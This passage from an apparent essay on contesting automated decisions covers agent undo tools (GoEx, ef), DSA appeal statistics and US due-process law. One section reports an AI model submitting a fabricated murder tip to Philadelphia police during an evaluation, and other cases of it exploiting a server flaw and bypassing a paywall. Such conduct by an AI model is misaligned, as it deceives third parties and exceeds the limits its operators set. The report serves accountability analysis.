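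Knight's shareholders lost about 70% of their holdings' value, and a group of other firms had to rescue the company. Schapiro still defended the decision. She saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes, and said the firm needed to bear those costs itself. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes her view that clearly defined rules on which trades exchanges could break had given the market certainty.

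A more lenient exchange could have considered, in each case, who had made an honest mistake and who could afford the loss. But Knight had made millions of trades, and the investors on the other side would have had to wait to learn what they owned. Many had probably already traded again, assuming the first deal was final. A large firm could also have lobbied for leniency in a way a small investor could not. And if firms expect an exchange to rescue them, they have less reason to check their software.

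These are good reasons for fixed cutoffs in trading, where relief for one person is a loss for another. They are weaker when redress harms no third party. Restoring an honest user's account takes nothing from other users, so a platform can consider her circumstances even if she missed the appeal deadline.

### GoEx, an undo function for AI agents

An AI agent may work across a dozen services, and no single body can cancel everything it did there. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early program to deal with this. The program carries out the actions a language model proposes and tries to keep a way to reverse each one.

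A person usually approves an agent's code before it runs, but code is hard to understand. Patil and colleagues designed GoEx to let the code run first and have the person judge the result, which may reveal more than the code does. They accept that some work, such as an audit report, may be better judged by the process behind it. They also accept that acting first can do damage, so GoEx has two safeguards.

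GoEx's undo function looks in a list for an action that would reverse the one the agent took. If the list has no match, the language model writes a reverse action, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues are willing to let the model be wrong once for each type of action. One such mistake may be fine for a calendar entry, but not for the only copy of a company's accounts. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the list themselves and restrict the agent to actions on it.

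The other safeguard, for actions that can't be undone, is "damage confinement", which limits what the agent can reach. GoEx searches the user's request for the name of a service and unlocks only the login for that service. An agent asked to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, would get access to Slack but not to the user's bank. This check is crude, because a request that mentioned the bank only to forbid its use might unlock it. It also doesn't prevent mistakes within the permitted service, such as sending the wrong email.

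How much an undo function can restore depends on the action.

| Agent's action | What someone can restore | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a database | The old records | Decisions that people or programs based on the wrong records |
| Changes or deletes a file | An earlier version, if the system saved one | Work that someone did on the wrong version |
| Sends a message | The chat channel, by deleting the message, or the reader's understanding, by sending a correction | The secrecy of anything the reader saw |
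| Makes a payment | The money, if the recipient or a bank returns it | Late fees in the meantime, or the full sum if the recipient disappears |

GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change. In the first, the model writes a reverse command, and GoEx tests the original command and its reverse on a small imitation of the database before the user decides. Other people can keep using the real database, but the reverse command may have unexpected effects. In the second, the database keeps the change provisional until the user accepts or reverses it. This guarantees that the change can be fully reversed, but it is slower, and other users may have to wait. Strictly speaking, the second method is a form of real-time control, because the change does not become final until a person approves it.

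For files, GoEx can use Git, a program that stores successive versions of a developer's work. Git only tracks the folder where the user has set it up, so GoEx confines the agent to that folder. Combining the two safeguards is useful because the agent can then only change files that the user can recover.

Similar actions can differ in whether they can be undone. GoEx can save a copy of an email before the agent deletes it, so the user can reverse the deletion, but it cannot take back an email that the agent has sent. Patil and colleagues suggest letting an agent read email but not send any, which removes this danger but also makes the agent much less useful.

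The paper treats payments mainly as a risk to avoid by withholding the agent's access to the bank. This is sensible because a refund is a new payment that somebody else has to make. A credit-card holder can legally require the card issuer to investigate, but a user whose agent sent a bank transfer to a fraudster may have nobody to pursue.

Patil and colleagues describe how GoEx works and have released its code, but they do not measure how often the model writes a correct undo or how often users notice a bad result. The agent's user reviews the result, but the agent may have harmed someone else. If the agent emails a colleague's salary to the whole office, the colleague bears the consequences even if the user apologises.

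### Holding changes back until someone accepts them

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, describes a newer tool called ef that applies the idea of provisional changes to almost any program on a Linux computer. Ef gives the program a private view of the computer's files, so the program runs as if it were changing the real ones while ef collects the changes in a temporary folder. The user then accepts all, some or none of the changes.

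Their first example is a command that a language model wrote to delete the folder containing a script. If the user ran it from the wrong place, it would delete every file the user had permission to change. With ef, the user would see a list of the affected files, including family photographs, before choosing whether to apply the changes. The user therefore doesn't have to work out what an obscure command would do.

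The user can also run a second command as if the first command's changes had already taken effect, and review both later. An agent could finish a long task this way before anyone had to look at it. But the list of changes would be longer, and a tired user could accept 300 of them as carelessly as the Citigroup trader dismissed 711 warnings.

Holding back changes to files does not prevent a leak. Lamprou and colleagues describe a version of eslint-scope, a software package, whose installation script read users' login tokens and sent them over the internet. Discarding the script's changes afterwards would not have made the tokens secret again. To prevent the leak, the user would have had to hide the tokens from the script or cut off its network access, and ef can do both. But Lamprou and colleagues designed ef to guard against accidents, not to stop a malicious program that is trying to escape.

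These tools suit work on a user's own computer, where a delay rarely hurts anyone else. They are harder to apply to a message or a payment, which has no effect until it is sent. An operator can hold a payment in a queue for an hour, but the recipient has to wait, and the undo function stops working when the hour ends.

### When the remedy comes too late

Even a decision that an operator can fully reverse may do permanent harm if the reversal takes too long. Suppose a protest group posts an invitation on Wednesday to a march on Saturday, and a platform wrongly removes the post at once. The platform restores it in full on Monday and records a successful appeal, but by then the march is over.

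The value of redress can fall quickly. In a rough model, a post normally gets half of its views on the first day, half of the remainder on the second, and so on, and a restored post gets only the views still to come.

| When the platform restores the post | Share of the views before the march that it still gets |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | 43% |
| Friday evening | 14% |
| Saturday evening or later | None |

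The platform could promote the restored post to make up for lost views, but that too would help only before Saturday evening. It could therefore sort appeals by when redress loses its value instead of when they arrive. This would tempt some users to invent deadlines, so staff would need to check them, which is easy for an election and harder for a private event. Money might cover the group's printing costs but could not replace the march.

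Delay can also make a wrong decision harder to reverse, because other people act on it. Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback on an agent's mistake comes late, further changes may already depend on the mistake. If an agent enters the wrong prices in an online shop on Monday, the owner can restore the price list in seconds on Friday, but must also decide whether to honour four days of orders. Customers whose orders are cancelled are in much the same position as traders whose purchases an exchange cancels.

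### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated test. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website with a form for tips.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. It had not barred the model from filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of the killer.

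The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to the police statement in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

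During those 81 days, nobody outside Anthropic could have contested what the model had done. The police didn't know that software had written the tip, and the victim's family didn't know about the tip at all. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person who lived nearby. The police could have deleted the tip later, but they could not have recovered the time, and the person they questioned might never have learned why.

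The effect of an unnoticed error on contestation is easy to put into a formula:

share of harm repaired = *n* × *a* × *w* × *r*

Here *n* is the chance that an affected person learns of the error, *a* the chance that they then challenge it, *w* the chance that a justified challenge succeeds, and *r* the share of the harm that redress repairs. If these are 80%, 25%, 75% and 60%, appeals repair 9% of the harm. If *n* is zero, they repair nothing, however good the process is.

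Anthropic disclosed the tip, along with other cases, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved US government websites and notified each agency. It also began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches these actions.

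Turning off access is the most dependable of these measures because it works even if nobody notices a mistake. But it applies only to Anthropic's internal evaluations, so it would not stop a customer's agent from filling in the same form. Anthropic also described the impact of the cases it had identified so far as minimal, which is fair for a tip that went straight to spam but cannot apply to cases nobody has found.

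When affected people are unlikely to spot an error, the operator has to search its own records and tell them. It would help to give each agent session an identifier that it presents to the services it uses, as Patil and colleagues suggest. The Philadelphia police could then have set aside tips from AI agents as they arrived, and Anthropic could have told the police exactly which entry to delete. The identifier would work only if operators attached it and websites recorded it, and an operator with something to hide could leave it off.

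## Do people appeal, and do appeals correct errors? Evidence from online platforms

Large online platforms offer the best evidence on how often people challenge decisions and how often they win, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to publish the number of complaints and their results. In the two years after the Act began to apply, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that had made them, and the platforms reversed 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Courts could not have handled that many cases. But we can't tell from these figures how many wrong decisions nobody appealed.

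### From a removed post to a court

Suppose a platform removes a Belgian baker's video because its software mistakes icing sugar for drugs. Article 17 of the Act requires the platform to send her a statement of reasons that gives the grounds for the removal and discloses any use of automation. The platform also files the statement, without her personal data, in a public database.

Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must deal with the complaint promptly and may not leave the decision to software alone. People who report a post can use the same procedure if the platform decides to leave the post up.

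If the platform rejects her complaint, she can turn to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21. These bodies are independent organisations certified by national regulators. They should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in exceptional cases. Eleven were operating in September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All eleven are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses.

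The platform has to engage with the dispute body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. A court can give the baker a binding judgment, but few people would hire a lawyer over one video.

### How many decisions people appeal

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' figures for the second half of 2025, the first period for which platforms reported in a common format. These platforms disclosed the outcome of 45.3 million complaints and reversed their decision, fully or partly, in 39.1% of them. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how many succeeded.

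Calculating an appeal rate also requires the number of decisions that people could have appealed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects those figures for the EU's eight largest social media platforms. Together they reported about 794 million actions to enforce their own terms, and about 1.2 million more in response to notices of illegal content. The table covers the five platforms for which complaint figures are also available.

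| Platform | Decisions | Complaints | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Reversals as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 259 million | 15.4 million | 6.0% | 46.2% | 2.8% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 228 million | 15.3 million | 6.7% | 36% | 2.4% |
| YouTube, including adverts | 79 million | 7.0 million | 8.9% | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| Snapchat | 20 million | 0.1 million | 0.7% | 11.8% | Under 0.1% |
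| Total | 585 million | 37.9 million | 6.5% | 35% | 2.3% |

People therefore appealed about one decision in fifteen. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the platforms' reports don't match the public database. TikTok reported 259 million decisions but filed only 169 million statements of reasons. If the database is correct, the appeal rate for these five platforms was 8.2%. Trujillo and colleagues found larger gaps elsewhere. Snapchat, for example, reported almost 20 million actions on its own initiative, but the database contains fewer than a million.

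People with a real grievance probably appeal at an even higher rate, because many moderation decisions are against spammers and operators of fake accounts, who have little reason to appeal. More than three-quarters of Meta's statements of reasons concern accounts, though the database does not show how many of those accounts were fake.

### What platforms count as a reversal

Reversal rates differ widely between services. SHEIN, an online clothing shop, reversed 93.5% of appealed decisions, Google Shopping 90.3%, Amazon 67.1% and YouTube 9.6%. These rates cover only the decisions that people appealed, so the gap between SHEIN and YouTube does not mean that SHEIN's moderation is ten times worse.

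Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, helps explain the high rates at marketplaces. Google Shopping takes most of its actions before a product listing appears. Google may reverse a decision because the seller has supplied more information or a second review reached a different result. For some sellers, an appeal may therefore work like the second stage of an application.

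The report also gives reason to doubt YouTube's low reversal rate. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 2.2 million complaints, including those about adverts, and reversed 40% of the decisions it reviewed. In the second half it received 7.0 million and reversed 9.6%. Successful complaints fell much less, from about 870,000 to about 670,000, so most of the drop in the rate came from millions of additional unsuccessful complaints.

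Advertisers and ordinary users also have different chances of winning an appeal. Of the decisions it reviewed in the first half of the year, YouTube reversed 36% of those about adverts and 56% of those about other content. Most of the reversals in the second group lifted restrictions on a creator's advertising income, so neither figure shows how often YouTube restores a removed video after an appeal. Google calls these reversals an expected outcome and encourages creators to appeal if they think its systems have made a mistake.

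### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* describes the reversal rate as the closest thing in the Act to a self-graded error rate. But the reversal rate also depends on who appeals. The table shows four hypothetical platforms that each make a million decisions and whose reviewers judge every appeal correctly.

| Platform | Decisions that are wrong | Wrongly treated users who appeal | Rightly treated users who appeal | Justified appeals | Unjustified appeals | Reversal rate |
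|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 51% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 5% | 10,000 | 47,500 | 17% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |

Platforms A and C have almost the same reversal rate, although A makes five times as many mistakes. A and B make the same number of mistakes, but B's reversal rate is a third of A's because more of the users B treated correctly appeal anyway. D makes the most mistakes and has the lowest reversal rate. D is the only platform whose reversal rate equals its error rate, because its users are equally likely to appeal whether they were treated wrongly or correctly.

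If reviewers are always right, then

error rate = appeal rate × reversal rate ÷ share of wrongly treated users who appeal

TikTok's appeal rate multiplied by its reversal rate is about 2.8%. The published figures are compatible with an error rate of about 5.5%, if half of its wrongly treated users appealed, or about 28%, if only a tenth did.

Platforms also report the "precision" of their automated moderation, which is the share of the content it acts on that broke the rules. TikTok reported 97.6%, which would mean about 2.4% of its automated actions were mistakes. But users successfully appealed 2.8% of its decisions. The two figures don't cover exactly the same decisions, and reviewers may have restored some posts that did break the rules. Still, TikTok's precision figure looks too high unless nearly every user who was wrongly treated appealed.

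The formula also omits harmful posts that stay up, the other kind of error Douek discusses. Facebook reported that its software caught only 52% of the content it should have.

### Why a high win rate can mislead

Very few people take a dispute to an out-of-court body. These bodies received 14,989 disputes about the largest platforms in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints the platforms had rejected. The people who did use them seem to have done very well, since 85.5% of the 7,770 decisions went against the platform. For the first half of the year, the European Commission reported that these bodies overturned only 52% of the platforms' decisions in closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

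The more likely explanation is that dispute bodies increasingly decided cases without seeing the content. Platforms are unlikely to have become that much worse within six months.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). When the Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

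Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* records more than 24,000 disputes received in that year, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The Centre had made 10,285 decisions by the end of March, taking 65 days on average. After seeing the content, it agreed with the platform in 1,193 cases and disagreed in 1,714. The other 7,378 decisions, or 72%, were defaults.

Users won 88% of cases if defaults count as wins, and 59% of the cases where the Centre saw the content. The second figure is much more informative, because a default is no evidence that the platform judged the content wrongly.

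The 59% is not typical of all disputes either, because platforms supplied content much more often for some kinds of dispute than for others.

| What the user challenged | Decisions | Decisions after seeing the content | User's win rate in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | About 5,200 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of a post | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove someone else's post | More than 3,200 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

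Account suspensions were the largest group and had the lowest win rate, but they made up only about 5% of the cases in which the Centre saw the content. If the default cases had gone the same way as reviewed cases of the same kind, users would have won about 47% overall. This is a rough estimate. A platform might hold back the cases it expects to lose, or it might fail to find the content.

About half of the reviewed cases concerned posts reported as hate speech, and many came from organisations that specialise in the subject. These organisations probably choose stronger cases than an ordinary user would. The Centre sided with the user in 70% of the hate speech cases, which is a reason to examine how platforms apply their hate speech rules but does not mean that platforms are wrong about 70% of all hate speech reports.

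### Why platforms withhold content, and what follows

Platforms have told the Centre that they could not find the content, or have sent other information instead, such as the user's profile description. Some have justified not sending content by arguing that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules. The Centre disputes this.

In 2025, YouTube said the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data (*YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, 2025). YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement with the Centre and begun to send it content, which suggests the objection was at least partly practical. YouTube still maintains that comments fall outside the Act.

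The problem is worst for suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Camille Hanson runs her business from Portugal, so she could presumably have gone to a dispute body even after Meta ruled out another review. The Centre would probably have decided in her favour by default after about two months, without anyone independent looking at what she had posted, and Meta could still have left her accounts suspended.

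Even when a case is reviewed, there may be no redress. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Google reported that it had implemented none of the decisions against it in the first half of 2025. But there were only 66, and Google may already have conceded the cases it thought it had got wrong, because it reviews each case itself before the dispute body decides.

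The procedure does work for some people. TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, but the Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok later told the Centre that it had implemented the decision. In another case, Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude about three months after the photographer took the case to the Centre.

Sullivan and colleagues also argue that the current fee structure rewards dispute bodies for handling many cases instead of handling them well, and they want researchers to study its effects soon. When platforms must pay a body whatever the result, it has a reason to attract as many users as it can. Default decisions are quick to write and please users at first, but they seldom settle anything.

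### HateAid's test of complaints about illegal posts

Most complaints come from people who want a post or account restored. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested how well the system serves people who want illegal content removed (*Rights without reach*, 2025). Between April 2024 and July 2025, it reported 301 posts that its lawyers considered very likely to be illegal, and made 134 internal complaints when platforms refused to act.

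The share of complaints that succeeded fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. The platforms followed different patterns.

| Platform | Posts removed after the first report, 2024 | 2025 | Successful complaints, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | 41% | 37.5% | 6% |
| Instagram | 29% | 40% | 33% | None |
| TikTok | 26% | 46% | 19% | None |
| X | About 67% | About 67% | 18% | 21% |
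| All, including YouTube | 44% | 47% | 24% | 7.2% |

A falling success rate is not always bad. TikTok removed far more posts after the first report in 2025, so the remaining complaints may have been harder cases. The same could be partly true of Instagram, although it removed a smaller share of posts overall in 2025 than in 2024. Harder cases cannot explain Facebook's results, because Facebook removed fewer posts at both stages.

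Meta relaxed its rules on hateful content in January 2025, which may explain the change at Facebook. HateAid replies that a company's rules do not change what is illegal, and gives examples of similar insults that Facebook removed in 2024 but left up in 2025. Facebook did decide complaints faster, though this is only a small improvement for the people targeted when it refuses to remove a post. In 2024, half of HateAid's complaints took Facebook more than a week to decide, while in 2025 it decided 94% within three days.

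The numbers are too small to measure trends precisely. The 7.2% is fewer than ten successful complaints, and HateAid says its results are not representative. HateAid chose the posts itself, and a court might have disagreed with its lawyers about some of them. But the test has an advantage over the platforms' own statistics, because lawyers independent of the platforms had judged each post before the platform did.

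HateAid also doubts that people decided all the complaints. In 2024 TikTok decided 76% of them in exactly 30 minutes, and X decided 88% of complaints within an hour during the project. X says that people review every complaint. The timing does not prove that software made the decisions, but a regulator could find out by inspecting the platforms' records. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in January how it enforces the ban on fully automated complaint decisions.

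A smaller company's figures also suggest that appeals succeed less often when they come from people who reported a post than from people whose own content or accounts were restricted. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 42% of appeals from users it had restricted. Most appeals from people who had reported posts were invalid because they did not concern an earlier decision. That left only nine for Automattic to judge, and it approved one.

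HateAid also took 50 disputes to out-of-court bodies, and the results varied widely between them. A German body, User Rights, upheld HateAid's view in every case it closed, and platforms removed 73% of the posts in its cases. An Austrian body decided one of 14 cases, and a Maltese one decided none of 11. Across all the bodies, platforms removed the post after about two-thirds of decisions, so a non-binding decision can still persuade a platform. This is a much better result than the handful of successes that Appeals Centre Europe knows of from its three civil society groups. Even after every stage HateAid tried, platforms had removed only 57% of the posts it reported.

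### Do appeals change the system?

Successful appeals could also prompt a platform to repair a faulty filter, like the one that blocked volunteers who were making masks. The platforms' complaint figures show how many decisions they reversed, but not whether they changed a rule or retrained their software as a result.

Reversal rates are a poor measure of whether platforms learn from successful appeals. Google Shopping's reversal rate rose from 73% in the first half of 2025 to 90.3% in the second. Google may have learned little from the first million successful appeals, but it may also have introduced a stricter filter, or sellers may have become better at supplying the missing information. A falling rate would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean fewer mistakes or less sympathetic reviewers.

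The clearest changes have come after regulators intervened. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process did not let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* notes that the Irish regulator had passed dozens of user complaints to the investigation. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its reporting and appeals tools.

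On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to simplify how people report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Users should be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. In Germany, an online service corrected its complaints process as soon as the regulator opened proceedings, according to heise online's *DSA Report*.

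These cases suggest that complaints can change a system if they reach someone with power over the operator. But these changes make reporting and complaining easier without directly reducing the number of wrong decisions. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls Meta's improvements superficial and points out that the problem of unjustified account suspensions remains unsolved. Appeals Centre Europe has tried to influence the rules more directly by sending the Commission examples of hate speech that platforms repeatedly left up. It is too early to tell whether the platforms will moderate such posts differently.

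### The 1.65 million "suspensions"

The Act also lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly make clearly unfounded complaints. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 1,654,304 such suspensions in the second half of 2025 and concludes that platforms suspend far more people for bad appeals than for bad reports. If that were right, fear of losing access to the complaints system could discourage people with a good case from appealing.

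Most of these suspensions probably did not affect a person's account or their right to complain. Of the 1.65 million, 1,516,915 were on YouTube, yet Google stated in its previous report that YouTube does not restrict users' ability to complain. For adverts, it counted each appeal that it had declined to process, including 114,362 on YouTube in the first half of the year. If Google used the same method again, more than nine-tenths of the suspensions were unprocessed appeals about adverts, and a single advertiser could have sent hundreds of them.

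In the first half of 2025, Google Shopping stopped 40,355 users from submitting further complaints. Google says it does this to users who intentionally misuse the process, and it closes their complaints without assessing them. A platform has to protect its reviewers from people who send the same hopeless appeal every day, or honest users will wait longer. But once it stops reading someone's complaints, it can't notice when one is justified. Checking a random sample of the complaints it closes this way would show how often they are justified.

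## When must a hearing come before the decision? Administrative law

A platform can remove a post before hearing from the user, but a US public agency must sometimes hold a hearing before it acts. The Constitution forbids governments to take a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and courts have been working out for more than half a century when that requires a hearing first. Their rulings bind public bodies, not private companies such as Meta, but they deal with timing more directly than the GDPR's right to contest does.

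### Welfare payments: a hearing first

In the 1960s, New York City stopped Juan DeJesus's welfare payments because he refused treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. He was one of 20 residents whose lawsuits led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, but nobody determined whether he used drugs.

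After the residents sued, the city adopted a new procedure. A caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor then wrote to explain why the city planned to stop the payments. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could get a full hearing, with witnesses and an independent officer, only after the payments had stopped. Anyone who won received all the money the city had wrongly withheld.

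The Court held that this was not enough, even though the later hearing was fair and came with full back pay. Ending welfare may deprive a recipient of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who has to spend the day finding food is also less able to challenge the welfare office, so a wrong decision is less likely to be corrected. New York's rules required a hearing within ten working days and a decision within another twelve, but officials admitted they did not meet these limits.

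The hearing before the cut could be simpler than a trial. The city had to give recipients timely notice with reasons, a chance to speak to the decision-maker in person, and a chance to question witnesses against them. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the city did not have to supply one. The decision-maker had to be impartial and explain the decision.

### Disability benefits: a hearing later

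George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he replied that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him it thought his disability had ended, and invited him to send more evidence. He disputed part of its account, but his benefits stopped after July.

In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his disability benefits were stopped. In the judgment, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court contrasted his position with that of a welfare recipient. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so a disabled worker may have savings or other income, and one who has neither could apply for welfare. Most of the evidence comes from reports by doctors, who can explain themselves in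 writing better than most welfare recipients can. Eldridge could also see his file and answer the agency's reasons before it stopped his payments.

The decision set out a general test, which the law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), summarises as three things for a court to weigh:

- the value of what the person stands to lose
- the probable benefit of extra or different procedures, which depends on how often the existing ones go wrong
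- the government's interests, including the cost of the extra procedures

Justice William Brennan, who had written the Goldberg judgment, dissented. He pointed out that after the benefits stopped, Eldridge's family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. The majority had reasoned about disabled workers in general, and Eldridge was worse off than the typical worker. A rule for a whole class is cheaper to run than an inquiry into each person's savings, but it will leave some people without enough protection.

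The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. They quoted reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that people had pursued to a later stage of appeal. Courts were struggling with the difference between reversal rates and error rates decades before platforms published either.

### Weighing one automated cut

Suppose a state's software checks who still qualifies for a benefit of $900 a month, and 10% of the cutoffs it proposes are wrong. Anyone wrongly cut off gets all the missed payments after an appeal that takes several months. The state could stop the payments and wait for appeals, or it could add one of two safeguards.

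The cheaper safeguard is a letter that gives reasons and allows ten days to reply in writing. It costs $20 to handle and catches 40% of the wrong cuts. A hearing costs $300, takes a month to arrange and catches 70%. The state keeps paying in the meantime, including to the 90% who no longer qualify, which adds an average of $270 per letter and $810 per hearing.

| | Household with other income | Household with none |
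|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong cut that back pay cannot repair | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Harm a letter prevents, per proposed cut | $320 | $1,200 |
| Letter's benefit after its $290 cost | $30 | $910 |
| Harm a hearing prevents, per proposed cut | $560 | $2,100 |
| Hearing's benefit after its $1,110 cost | −$550 | $990 |

The letter is better for the household with other income, and the hearing is better for the household with none. With these numbers, the balancing test gives the same results as the two cases. The calculation has the same form as the earlier one for checking an AI agent's payments, with the hearing in place of the human reviewer.

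Courts do not do this arithmetic, and a modest change in one estimate could reverse the result. If the hearing caught only 60% of mistakes, the letter would be better for both households. The arithmetic also leaves out a person's interest in being heard, which has value even when the hearing doesn't change the decision. But it shows what an agency must find out before it can defend its choice, especially how often its software is wrong.

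### When the agency may act first

In Goldberg, the U.S. Supreme Court listed cases in which officials could lawfully act at once and hold a hearing afterwards. Officials had seized mislabelled vitamins and food unfit to eat, and had suspended a company's exemption from the rules on registering shares. In each case, delay threatened the public and the owner's interest was less important.

The food case, from 1908, concerned poultry in a Chicago cold store. If inspectors wrongly destroy a merchant's stock, a court can later make the city pay for it. But if they wait for a hearing and the meat is rotten, somebody may eat it, and money can't undo the harm. Because the owner's loss is easier to put right than the public's, the owner's hearing comes after the stock is destroyed.

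The later hearing must be prompt because it is the first chance anyone has to test the decision. Freezing a bank account can stop a theft within seconds, but an innocent customer's losses grow every day the account stays frozen. Once the bank has secured the money, the emergency no longer justifies making the customer wait six months for an answer.

Saving money does not usually count as an emergency. The lower court in Goldberg accepted that New York's wish to protect public funds was legitimate, but held that it did not outweigh a destitute person's need. If an agency stops paying someone who turns out not to qualify, it saves a few weeks of benefits, but if the person does qualify, a family may go without food.

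Courts have also excused the lack of a prior hearing when holding one was impossible. In Parratt v. Taylor (1981), prison staff negligently lost materials that a prisoner had ordered by post. The state could not have held a hearing on a loss it did not expect, so a later claim for compensation was enough. Citron considers whether governments could use this argument to excuse programming mistakes, and notes that later rulings confine it to cases where a prior hearing is impossible. The argument fits software badly because an agency that runs one program on 100,000 claims knows that the program will make some mistakes, and it decides when each letter goes out.

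### One wrong rule, thousands of wrong decisions

Lawyers traditionally separate making a rule, which the public can comment on, from applying it to a person, who can ask for a hearing. Citron argues that automated systems do both at once without either safeguard, because a programmer who mistranslates a law into code has in effect made a new rule that the public had no chance to comment on.

Colorado's benefits system is the main example. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and it made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in the law. The state took about two years to correct that rule, although newspapers had reported it. Meanwhile, staff entered false data into the system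 to get correct decisions from it.

Caseworkers in Colorado reviewed and finalised the decisions, as they did in similar systems in California and Texas, but the errors still got through. Automation bias probably contributed. A caseworker may also not be able to tell that a rule is wrong if the screen shows only its result.

The California and Texas systems cut off some claimants without any notice, and some notices gave almost no reasons. The Colorado and Texas systems kept no audit trail, meaning a record of the facts and rules behind each step. In Colorado, a hearing officer could not easily find out whether a person had lost food stamps because of a wrong fact, a wrong rule or both.

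Citron thinks courts applying the Mathews test would refuse to make the state pay for an expert to study the code. Suppose an expert costs $50,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a wrong rule that has cost the claimant $3,000. The expected benefit to her is $600, so hiring the expert doesn't seem worth the money. But if the same rule has cost 2,000 people $3,000 each, the expected benefit to all of them is $1.2 million.

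Citron traces this mistake to the kind of case judges developed the test for. When the Supreme Court considered hearings for suspended school pupils in 1975, each extra hearing would have cost about as much as the last. Correcting software costs money once and benefits every later case at almost no extra cost. Citron therefore wants courts to compare the cost of an investigation with its value across all the cases the program will decide.

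This is persuasive, but the larger benefit appears only if the agency corrects the code, so the court's order has to cover the rule as well as the individual case. If a court pays $50,000 for an expert in one woman's case and then orders the agency to restore only her benefits, it has spent that money on a remedy worth $3,000.

Citron also proposes cheaper measures that do not depend on a claimant. Agencies would test software on realistic cases written by independent policy experts, before launch and whenever the law changes, and suppliers would publish their code. Hearing officers would explain how much they had relied on the computer, and research suggests that having to explain this reduces automation bias. Lawfare adds that agencies should test the appeal process with real examples before they start using a system.

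### Robodebt: 424 rulings that changed nothing

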